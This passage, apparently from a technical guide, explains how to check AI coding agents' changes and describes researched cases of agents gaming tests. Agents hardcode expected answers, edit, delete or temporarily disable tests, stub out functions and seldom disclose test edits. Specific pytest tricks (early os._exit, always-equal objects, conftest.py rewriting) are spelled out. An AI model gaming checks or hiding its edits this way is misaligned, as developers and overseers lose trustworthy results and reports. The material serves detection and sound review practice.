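Or it can leave the tests alone and add a branch to `pricing.py` that returns the expected answer for the one book in the test, which is known as special-casing or hardcoding:

```
 def fetch_price(item):
+    if item.code == "BK-01":
+        return 1200
     return item.net_price
```

Any of these edits could have an honest purpose. If the government abolished the tax on books, 1,000 would be the right expected output. A shop might really sell one book at a fixed price. To judge an edit, the developer has to know the reason for it, which the diff doesn't show.

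A script can find edited tests and test settings from file names alone. But warning about every edited test file would be of little use, since Goel and colleagues found such edits in 81.5% of successful patches. Flagging narrower signs makes more sense, such as a new skip mark or a changed expected value in an existing test. Special-casing is harder to find because the special-case branch is in a file the agent had good reason to edit.

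Some gaming involves neither an edited test nor a copied answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, print part of a patch for a task that involved compressing data. The official test checked only whether the compressed result was shorter than another one. The agent's code made sure that it was:

```
if len(compData) >= len(baseComp) && len(baseComp) > 0 {
    compData = compData[:len(baseComp)-1]
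}
```

This compression code cuts off the end of its output if it is too long, and nobody can decompress what remains. A reader who knows what compression is for will notice this, but searching for copied test values won't reveal it. TESTJACK uses an AI agent to check each diff for hardcoded answers, special treatment of tested inputs, code that detects a test environment, tampering with the test software, and placeholder functions behind an interface that appears to work.

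Signs of gaming can be common while a model is in training, when passing the tests earns it a reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an automated review of a model's training sessions on repository tasks. The review found code fitted to the visible tests in 30.00% of sessions, tampering with the software that runs the tests in 8.25%, and tampering with the tests themselves in 3.69%. The pass rate was 59.99% overall, 51.62% for sessions that fitted code to the visible tests, and 41.47% for those that tampered with the test software. The review labelled suspicious behaviour and didn't establish that it caused any particular pass. Agents that developers use may also behave differently from a model in training.

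### Held-out tests, file edits and AI judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting test gaming on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent got a directory with the problem, an empty solution file, the test cases and a script to run them, and it could edit every file. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem. In one, any pair of the form (A, 1) is correct for the input 1, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass that test without hardcoding the pair or editing the test.

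The table shows what three commercial agents did on the other 145 problems. A heuristic solution follows some method but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, it might search properly for small inputs but always return 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues counted heuristic solutions as misbehaviour but not as outright gaming.

| Result | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
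|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect solution | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Edited test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded answers to four, Claude Code to three and Gemini to two. Gaming was therefore rare when the tests were sound and common when they weren't, although nine problems are too few to estimate precise rates. These models date from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer ones, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a different harness and found no significant overall trend over time.

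Gabor and colleagues' first detector was a set of held-out tests, which are run on the agent's finished work and which the agent never sees. They set aside 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, which may indicate hardcoded answers. Seven of these were gamed and three were heuristic, but the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, as did one hardcoded solution to an ambiguous problem from each agent. Two of Claude Code's three hardcoded solutions to the unambiguous problems failed even the visible tests, so a check that looks only at passing solutions would have skipped them.

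The second detector flagged any edit to the test files. It raised six alarms, all for Gemini, and in every case the solution was correct. In five cases, Gemini had deleted the test files after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had rewritten the test script and removed the time limit, which Gabor and colleagues counted as gaming. The detector missed all the hardcoded answers because they were in the solution file.

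The best method was an AI judge that read the problem and the finished solution file and classified the solution as legitimate, heuristic or gamed. As the judge, GPT-5 missed no gamed solutions by Codex or Claude Code on the unambiguous problems and raised one false alarm. On the ambiguous problems, it missed two and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, which the agent had added code to pass. The judge couldn't see the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake. Some judges also flagged a solution that calculated the right numbers and then adjusted the decimal places to suit each test.

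The judge's record is based on only about a dozen gamed solutions. People reviewed the solutions that a detector had flagged and spot-checked others, so the count could miss gaming that escaped every detector. Contest problems also fit in one file, which makes them easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on its more complex tasks, compared with about 1% for GPT-5 in EvilGenie. They still consider held-out tests useful as a cheap first filter, partly because text in the agent's code can mislead a judge but not a test.

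### A known trick and a pass that depends on it

Some gaming interferes with the test software itself. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three tricks that work against pytest:

- The program calls `os._exit(0)`, which stops Python immediately with the exit code for success, before pytest can record a failed assertion.
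- The function returns an object that claims to be equal to everything, so every comparison with an expected answer succeeds.
- The agent adds a file called `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically, and uses it to report failed tests as passed.

To decide whether a submission used one of these tricks to pass, they combined three conditions. A program must find a known trick in the code, the ordinary pytest evaluation must pass the submission, and a strict evaluation must fail it:

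$$\text{gamed} \iff \text{trick found} \ \land\ E_{\text{ordinary}} = 1 \ \land\ E_{\text{strict}} = 0$$

The strict evaluation loads the solution in a separate process instead of running pytest, calls the function on the same inputs and compares each result with the expected answer as text. A program that exits early fails because it returns no answer. An object that always compares as equal still has to produce the right text, and `conftest.py` has no effect because nothing loads it.

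Neither a trick in the code nor a disagreement between the two evaluations is enough on its own. The trick may never run or may not affect the result, and the rest of the solution may be correct anyway. The evaluations may disagree because the strict one rejects honest code. For example, if the shop's function returned 1200.0, pytest would accept it as equal to 1200, but a comparison of the text might not. When all three conditions hold, an innocent explanation is much less likely. Hu and colleagues checked 400 flagged submissions by hand, half with an early exit and half with a `conftest.py` trick, and confirmed them all.

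That audit shows that the alarms are reliable, but it doesn't show how much gaming the criterion misses. The criterion covers only the three listed tricks. It also can't detect a branch like the one for book BK-01, because the strict evaluation uses the same test inputs and the branch returns the expected answer for them. Hu and colleagues found that hardcoded answers were the main reason two of the models they trained passed any of the strict evaluation. Detecting hardcoded answers requires inputs that the agent hasn't seen.

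They used the criterion to test whether agents copy gaming from one another. Each agent received solutions to other tasks from a teammate that had learned to game its tests. After ten examples from a teammate that mainly used `conftest.py`, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed as gaming, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5.5's. When the teammate mainly used the early exit, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was lower, at 18.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a `conftest.py` trick looks like ordinary test setup, while a bare exit call has no obvious connection with the task. A `conftest.py` trick may well mislead a reviewer for the same reason.

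### Truthgate and impossible tasks

In most experiments, someone has to decide whether a pass was honest. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids this judgment by giving agents tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any pass must involve gaming. In one variant, a single expected value is wrong, as if the shop's test required 1,300 cents when the instructions imply 1,200. In another, the tests contradict each other. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, cites gaming rates of up to 76% for frontier models on this benchmark.

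In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench. The paper is a single-author preprint from the company Cygnux Labs, dated November 2026. Each agent worked in an isolated container without network access and could edit the solution and the visible tests. Software outside the container logged every tool call and kept a copy of the final files.

| Model | Gamed, one wrong expected value | Gamed, contradictory tests | Total |
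|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

Every gamed solution used special-casing, which can't satisfy two tests that require different answers for the same input. Ghosh analysed 55 gamed runs, including nine with a warning about monitoring. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case before running any test.

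None of the 55 left an edited test behind, so a check for changed test files would have caught none of them. The final files also don't show temporary edits. In three Sonnet runs across the experiments, the agent disabled the impossible assertion, ran the tests and then restored the file, so the edit appeared only in the log of tool calls.

Ghosh then compared several detectors on the 55 gamed runs and on 202 honest runs, in which an agent had passed the unaltered task.

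| Detector | Gamed runs flagged (of 55) | Honest runs flagged (of 202) |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with the full record | 55 | 5 |
| AI judge with only the agent's final report | 55 | 5 |
| Fixed rules applied to the logs and files | 27 | 5 |
| Keyword search of the full record | 13 | 10 |

The fixed rules checked for edited tests, tampering, network attempts and test values copied into the solution. They missed special cases that contained no distinctive value. A branch that returns 0 when the input `M` is 0 might be gaming or ordinary code, and a formula adjusted to fit the test data contains nothing for a rule to match. The judge could compare the code with the task and determine that the task didn't justify the special case.

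Its perfect score on the final reports is less impressive than it looks, because all 55 reports named the special case. After each run, Ghosh had asked the model to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned the special case in any of their 52 gamed runs, mostly because they had written no visible text. A team that relies on such disclosures therefore has to ask for them, and other models may disclose less.

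Ghosh also wrote 140 scripted examples of gaming and 20 honest decoys. The judge caught all 140 and passed every decoy. The rules caught 119, or 85%, compared with 49% of the real cases. They missed all 20 scripts that hid the copied values behind a hash, and one that put the special case in a helper file. The plain scripted cases were easy for the rules because Ghosh had written recognizable test values into them, which the models often didn't do. A detector's score on invented examples can therefore overstate how well it will work on real ones.

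Simple warnings prevented some of the gaming. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet gamed the tests in 22 when it received no warning, 8 when the instructions mentioned an AI reviewer, 6 when they mentioned a human reviewer, 6 when they stated only that the session was recorded, and 1 when they told it not to special-case tests. Its success on the original tasks barely changed. In a later experiment, Ghosh offered the model a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded, but the model did not use it for any of the remaining gaming. A separate demonstration showed that an agent able to edit its own transcript can hide actions from a judge that relies on that transcript.

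Ghosh had expected the fixed rules to catch gaming that the judge missed, and reported that they didn't. Reporting a result that went against this expectation makes the comparison more credible, but it is one study of short, single-function tasks with models from one company. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same model that did most of the gaming. Ghosh also developed the logging tool used in the study, and no independent team has repeated the work.

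### How many alarms would be right?

A team that runs such a detector on every change needs to know what share of its alarms are real. That depends on how common gaming is. Suppose that agents submit 1,000 changes and game the tests in 20 of them. The fixed rules flagged 27 of 55 gamed runs, so at the same rate they would flag about 10 of the 20. They also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, which works out to about 24 of the 980 honest changes:

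$$\frac{20 \times \frac{27}{55}}{20 \times \frac{27}{55} + 980 \times \frac{5}{202}} \approx \frac{10}{10 + 24} \approx 29\%$$

So about seven in ten of the rules' alarms would be false, and the rules would still miss 10 gamed changes. An AI judge with the rates from Truthgate would flag all 20 gamed changes and as many honest ones as the rules do, so 45% of its alarms would be right. Honest changes so outnumber gamed ones that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

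This result depends heavily on the assumption that agents gamed 2% of the changes. If they gamed 200 of the 1,000 changes instead, about 83% of the rules' alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 202 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 6%, or roughly 10 to 55 false alarms among the 980 honest changes.

The flags on honest runs in Truthgate weren't simple errors either. The operating system's counters confirmed that all five flags from the rules were real attempts to use the network. The judge flagged three runs in which the agent had made its code fit a faulty test in a supposedly sound task, and the rest involved attempts to install a Python package. A team might want to know about these events, but they aren't the gaming it was looking for, so separate labels would help. The rule for copied test values, taken alone, flagged none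 of the 202 honest runs, although a sample of that size can't exclude a true false-positive rate of nearly 2%. It caught 20 of the 44 gamed runs that Ghosh had kept apart from the rule's development.

### Is editing a test always gaming?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that edits a test but also writes a correct solution has gamed its tests. Gomez counts any change to the test files as gaming, whatever the quality of the solution. She tested eight models on the nine ambiguous problems from EvilGenie, and in 95 of 1,440 runs the agent changed a test file. In 70 of these, a separate check found the solution correct. In 10, the solution was wrong but passed the altered test. In the remaining 15, either the solution was wrong and still failed, or she could not classify the run.

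Gomez defends her definition on the grounds that she could set it before the experiment and that it doesn't depend on a later decision about which solutions are correct. It also fits how policies are written, since a rule against editing tests forbids the edit itself and not just a bad outcome. The objection is that an agent may be repairing a faulty test. Gabor and colleagues write that changing an ambiguous problem's test to accept every correct answer could be harmless or even desirable. They also note that in ImpossibleBench, many agents that broke the instruction not to edit tests had corrected a faulty one.

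How common gaming appears to be depends on the definition. In Gomez's study, agents given no special instructions gamed 85 of 360 runs (23.6%) by her definition. Excluding the 30 runs in which the agent edited a test but also produced a correct solution leaves 55 (15.3%). The definition matters less to her main finding, that a written policy and a tool for reporting faulty tests reduce gaming. With both in place, the rate fell by more than three quarters under either definition, to 5.3% by hers and 3.6% with the correct solutions excluded.

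Truthgate's pilot shows a related problem with labels based only on an agent's actions. Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tasks in which one test contradicted another, and at first didn't forbid editing the tests. In 9 of the first 12 runs, the model edited the contradictory test and reported the job as done. Labels based only on these actions classed all nine reports as lies. But the model had disclosed the edit in every report, for example by describing it as a correction to a typo in the test. The actions show whether an agent changed a test, but someone has to read its report to find out whether it concealed the change.

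In a shared project, a test edit can do harm even when the agent's solution is correct. Suppose the agent adds the tax properly but also weakens the shop's assertion to `fetch_price(book) > 0`. The price is right today, but the weakened test stays in the repository and will pass if a later change breaks the tax again. A developer can't count on the agent to mention such an edit. In Gomez's study, the agent disclosed the change in its submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 runs with changed test files. A diff against the base commit would show the edit unless the agent had reversed it. The developer can also run the original tests on the new code. If they fail, she still has to decide whether the code or the old test is wrong.

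## Do passing tests show that the change works?

Suppose the agent doesn't change the shop's tests and reports that they all pass on its corrected commit, 5a80c3f. This supports the change only if the tests ran on exactly the files in that commit and would have failed if the code were wrong. The developer can make sure the right files are tested by rerunning the tests herself. Finding out whether the tests would catch a mistake is harder, and researchers have repeatedly found wrong changes that passed every test.

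### Rerunning the tests from a commit

The agent's working directory is a poor place for this. It may contain files that the agent never committed, settings left over from its session, or an installed library that it edited to get something working. The developer starts in an empty directory instead:

```
$ git clone -q /home/ana/shop /tmp/check && cd /tmp/check
$ git checkout -q --detach 5a80c3f
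$ python -m venv /tmp/env
$ /tmp/env/bin/pip install -q --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
$ /tmp/env/bin/python -m pytest -q
46 passed, 1 skipped in 2.31s
```

The clone contains only committed files, so it has neither the leftover script `rename_calls.py` nor the ignored `.env`. If the tests fail because a source file is missing, the agent's commit is incomplete. If they fail because settings are missing, the developer only has to supply test settings.

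The third and fourth commands create an empty Python environment and install the packages that the shop needs. The file `requirements.txt` pins each package to an exact version, and `--require-hashes` makes the installer reject any package whose contents don't match a recorded hash. Without pins, the same commit could pass today and fail next month because a package had a new release. The agent can edit `requirements.txt` too, so changes to it should be checked in the diff. All of this should run in a container without passwords or keys, because the tests run whatever code the agent wrote.

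The test count in the last line of output matters as much as the exit code. Pytest returns an error if it finds no tests, but some test programs report success, as CTest did for Copilot. A count above zero can still be too low. If the base commit has 52 tests and the agent's commit has 47, someone should find out what happened to the other five.

A test program may also repeat an old result. Go's test command saves passing results and prints them again with the word "(cached)" if it detects no relevant change. The option `-count=1` forces a new run. Python keeps compiled copies of source files and normally reuses a copy if the source's size and modification time haven't changed. A fresh clone has none of these copies, but caches elsewhere on the machine may survive.

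A program that reads test results can also misread them. SWE-bench, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified is drawn from, uses scripts to extract test names and results from logs. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these scripts misread entries that ran over more than one line. In one log, a script took the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Correcting the scripts revealed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Most test programs can avoid this problem by writing their results to a structured file.

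Some tests are flaky, which means that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, perhaps because they depend on timing or a network. Repetition helps less than one might expect. A test that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

### Comparing results before and after the change

Running the tests only on the new code doesn't show what the change did. SWE-bench therefore uses two groups of tests, and a patch has to pass both. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. The pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards.

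| Base commit | Agent's commit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The change fixed what the test checks |
| Passes | Passes | The change preserved what the test checks |
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something, or the test expects outdated behaviour |
| Fails | Fails | The fix doesn't work, or the test can't run in this environment |

If an agent writes a new test along with its fix, the developer can copy the test into the old code and run it. A test that passes on the old code is no evidence that the fix works.

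The reason for the failure matters too. Suppose `fetch_price` leaves out the tax, and the agent adds the tax and the test `test_price`. On the previous commit, the test should fail because the function returns 1,000 instead of 1,200. On a commit from before the rename, it would fail because no function called `fetch_price` exists. That failure wouldn't show that the tax had been missing, though the later pass would show that the function has its new name.

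### A test that missed half the problem

Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, has a function called `PolyFit` that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. One SWE-bench task asks for a version that can handle missing values. The developers' test blanks out five whole rows of a table and checks that `PolyFit` gives the same curve as it does without those rows. An IBM agent, SWE-1.0, passed the test with a patch that begins like this:

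```
y = data["y"].dropna()
x = data["x"].dropna()
if x.shape[0] != y.shape[0]:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The patch discards missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. A correct version would discard the whole row if either value was missing. The difference is easy to see in a table with four rows, where x is 1, 2, 3, 4 and y is 10, 20, 30, 40:

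| What is missing | x values left | y values left | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values in row 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 10, 20, 40 | Correct pairs |
| Only x in row 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Error |
| x in row 2 and y in row 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 40 | Wrong pairs and no error |

The developers' test covers only the first case. Yu and colleagues added a test for the second, and the patch failed it. The third case would be the worst for a user, because the function would draw a plausible curve through points that aren't in the data. Diff coverage would have done little to reveal these gaps, since the developers' test runs nearly every line of the patch.

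Yu and colleagues found this patch by having a language model write extra tests, running them on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix, and reviewing any differences in the results by hand. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of the patches were wrong.

Tests can omit types of users, not just types of input. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a change to Django, a web framework, that was supposed to show a button to people with permission to add and view records. The agent's patch also required permission to change records. The original tests didn't include a user without that permission, so the patch passed.

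Tests an agent writes for its own fix are likely to have similar gaps. *XAgent* (2026) argues that tests generated from a bug report tend to cover the reported symptom rather than the underlying fault. In its example, a user reports a crash in one seaborn chart type, and a good test would also try related types.

### How many passing patches are wrong?

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches by three tools that solved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified, well below what later agents achieved. The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed each bug. When Wang and colleagues ran all of the projects' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. One Django patch failed a test in another file because it broke the decoding of old session data.

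Wang and colleagues then generated tests to look for differences in behavior between each patch and the developers' fix, and found some in 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake. In a sample of 77 patches that differed, they judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the 29.6% as the share of fixes that were wrong or caused regressions. Wang and colleagues themselves estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong.

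In March 2026, METR published a study of whether projects' maintainers would accept agents' patches, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

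The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large across the whole range.

A rejected patch may still work. The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue or had bugs, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that fewer patches failed the tests and more passed them but fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

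METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers had no CI results, and they might have recognized some of the human fixes because the bugs were old. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

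### Tests that reject correct code

A failed test can also mislead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4% of those audited), so at least 16% of the full benchmark is flawed.

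In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make pylint's diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function, `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description. A solution that gives this function another name fails before any test runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. For example, a single change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems in one function. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

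METR's maintainers found far fewer cases of this kind. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one issue. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, and a flawed test doesn't reject every patch.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Reviewers found both overly strict tests and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers judged weak test coverage to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents supervised by humans did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that classed 15–24% of the tasks as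 unsolvable. Some passes were also suspect because models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026) shows how to repair both kinds of flaw. One test required the program to store a piece of text in a particular internal format, although the task didn't. The repaired test checks only that the program processes the text. Another task involved removing a group of definitions from a program, but an agent left five in place. The original tests didn't check for those five, so the patch passed. The same patch fails five of the 74 checks in the repaired suite.

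### Comparing old and new code

Ordinary tests compare a program with answers that somebody wrote down. Differential testing needs no such list, because it runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. This suits the shop's rename, which shouldn't change any results. The developer can start the base commit on one port and the agent's commit on another, and send both the same request:

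```
$ curl "localhost:8001/items/BK-01?field=price"
1200
$ curl "localhost:8002/items/BK-01?field=price"
Internal Server Error
```

The second version fails at the hidden caller in `api.py`, which still looks up `get_price`. The shop's 46 passing tests evidently don't run that caller. A log of real requests would provide thousands of such comparisons with little extra work.

The method misses bugs that both versions share because it treats the old version as correct wherever the two should agree. After a bug fix, some results should differ, and someone has to decide which differences are mistakes. For this reason, Wang and colleagues compared agents' patches with the developers' fixes. In one SymPy task, the program wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent's patch turned off the check whenever automatic evaluation was off,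 so the program accepted ordinary points but also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates. The developers' version still rejected those.

The test inputs also have to be able to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found poor inputs in KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors. One task calculates relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If every random x is below 2, the right answer is always zero, and a program that ignores x and returns zero will pass. Another task averages the output of softmax, a function that turns a list of *n* numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the average is always 1/*n*, whatever the input. After adding tests for these and other gaps, they found that KernelBench had overstated the share of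 correct programs by 31 percentage points.

### Rules instead of examples

In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to try to break it. The `PolyFit` test already contained a suitable rule, that deleting incomplete rows beforehand shouldn't change the curve. It just tried the rule on a single pattern of gaps. A property-based version would look roughly like this:

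```
@given(table=tables_with_random_gaps())
def test_gaps(table):
    assert same_curve(PolyFit(table), PolyFit(table.dropna()))
```

Suppose a table has ten rows and each value is missing with probability one half. Only about one table in 1,000 would then have no half-empty row, since each row has an even chance of being either complete or completely blank:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

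So the wrong patch would very probably fail within a few tries. Hypothesis, the usual Python library for this, would then simplify the failing input, ideally to a small table with a single gap.

The result is only as good as the rule and the generated inputs. A version of `PolyFit` that always returned an empty curve would satisfy this rule. For the shop, the rule that tax never lowers a price would catch a negative tax rate but not a rate of 25% where the law requires 20%.

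### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures whether a set of tests would notice mistakes. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the tests have caught this altered version, or mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant survives. Suppose the shop gives a discount on ten or more copies:

```
if quantity >= 10:
    price = price * 90 // 100
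```

The tool might change `>=` to `>`, so that an order of exactly ten gets no discount. Tests with 5 and 20 copies run both lines, which gives full coverage, but they pass with either operator. The surviving mutant shows the developer that she needs a test with exactly ten copies.

The usual score is the share of mutants that the tests catch:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants caught}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

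An equivalent mutant behaves just like the original, so no test can catch it. For example, changing `quantity >= 10` to `quantity > 9` makes no difference if quantities are whole numbers. Someone often has to identify equivalent mutants by hand. The tests also have to run again for each mutant, which is slow on a large project.

Goel and colleagues used this method and found that the tests agents added caught 68.1% of planted faults. A high score is meaningful only if real mistakes resemble small edits to existing code. If the agent forgot to write the discount, there would be no line to alter. The tests may also contain the same misunderstanding as the program. If the discount should start at twelve copies but the agent wrote ten in both the program and the tests, the tests can catch every planted fault and still be wrong.

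### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input instead of a sample. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, the shop's tax calculation might look like this:

```
def withTax (net : Nat) : Nat := net * 120 / 100

theorem not_below_net (net : Nat) : net ≤ withTax net := by
  unfold withTax
  omega
```

The theorem states that the price with tax is at least the net price for every whole number from zero up. The last two lines prove this by replacing `withTax` with its definition and calling `omega`, a procedure that can settle inequalities of this kind. Lean checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent wrote the proof.

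Someone still has to read the theorem carefully. It would remain true if the rate were 125 instead of 120, so it doesn't show that the tax is right. It is also about a Lean function, while the shop runs Python, so someone has to establish that the two calculate the same thing. An agent can also leave a gap with the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts with only a warning, or assume what it was supposed to prove by adding an axiom. The command `#print axioms not_below_net` reveals both. The developer still relies on Lean's checker and on the compiler and hardware that run the program.

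### Porting Bun to another language

Some changes are too large for anyone to read line by line. Bun is a toolkit that runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and until 2026 most of it was written in a language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days. The final diff added just over a million lines, which would take one person about 2,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the translation.

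The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on either version without translation. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, credits this with making the port possible, because the tests could act as a conformance suite, a set that any version of the program has to pass. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files and checked a result 1,386,826 times. Checks inside a loop count each time they run, so the number of distinct checks is lower.

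The first CI runs had failures in 972 test files, and two days later only 23 files still had failures. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He first confirmed by hand that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. AI reviewers had examined the code, and he read much of it alongside the Zig original.

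The port also produced misleading passes and failures. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that do no real work. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Later, a test checked that the program would refuse a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed the test because it used less memory per level and read the file successfully.

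By July 2026, the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages, shown here in simplified form:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)            // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)    // Rust
```

In Zig, the call to `insertStale` always runs. In Rust, the call was inside `debug_assert!`, and Rust removes `debug_assert!` and its contents from release builds, which are the ones users get. As a result, automatic reloading stopped working in some web projects. Debug builds still worked, so a test could have revealed the mistake only if it ran on the release build.

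Another regression came from a placeholder that an agent never replaced. The placeholder lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test suite can have more than a million checks and still not include a project that large.

After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. It has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 pull requests, though some of the bugs it found may have come from the Zig version. The team also went through 11 rounds of AI security review. Rust's compiler provides a limited form of proof by rejecting code that could use memory after releasing it. That guarantee doesn't cover blocks marked `unsafe`, which make up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust.

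Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison searched his copy of Claude Code and found the Bun version number 1.4.0, when the latest official release was 1.3.14. This supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the new version but doesn't show how well it works. The count of 19 regressions is a minimum, because it includes only those the team knew about.

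## How should people and AI models review an agent's diff?

Bun's port passed its test suite but still had at least 19 regressions. Because tests can miss regressions, most teams also want someone to read a change before they merge it. In a code review, someone other than the author reads the diff, comments on it and decides whether it is ready. Agents can write diffs faster than people can read them, so a team has to choose which parts people should read closely and which it can leave to an AI reviewer.

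### How much review do agents' changes get?

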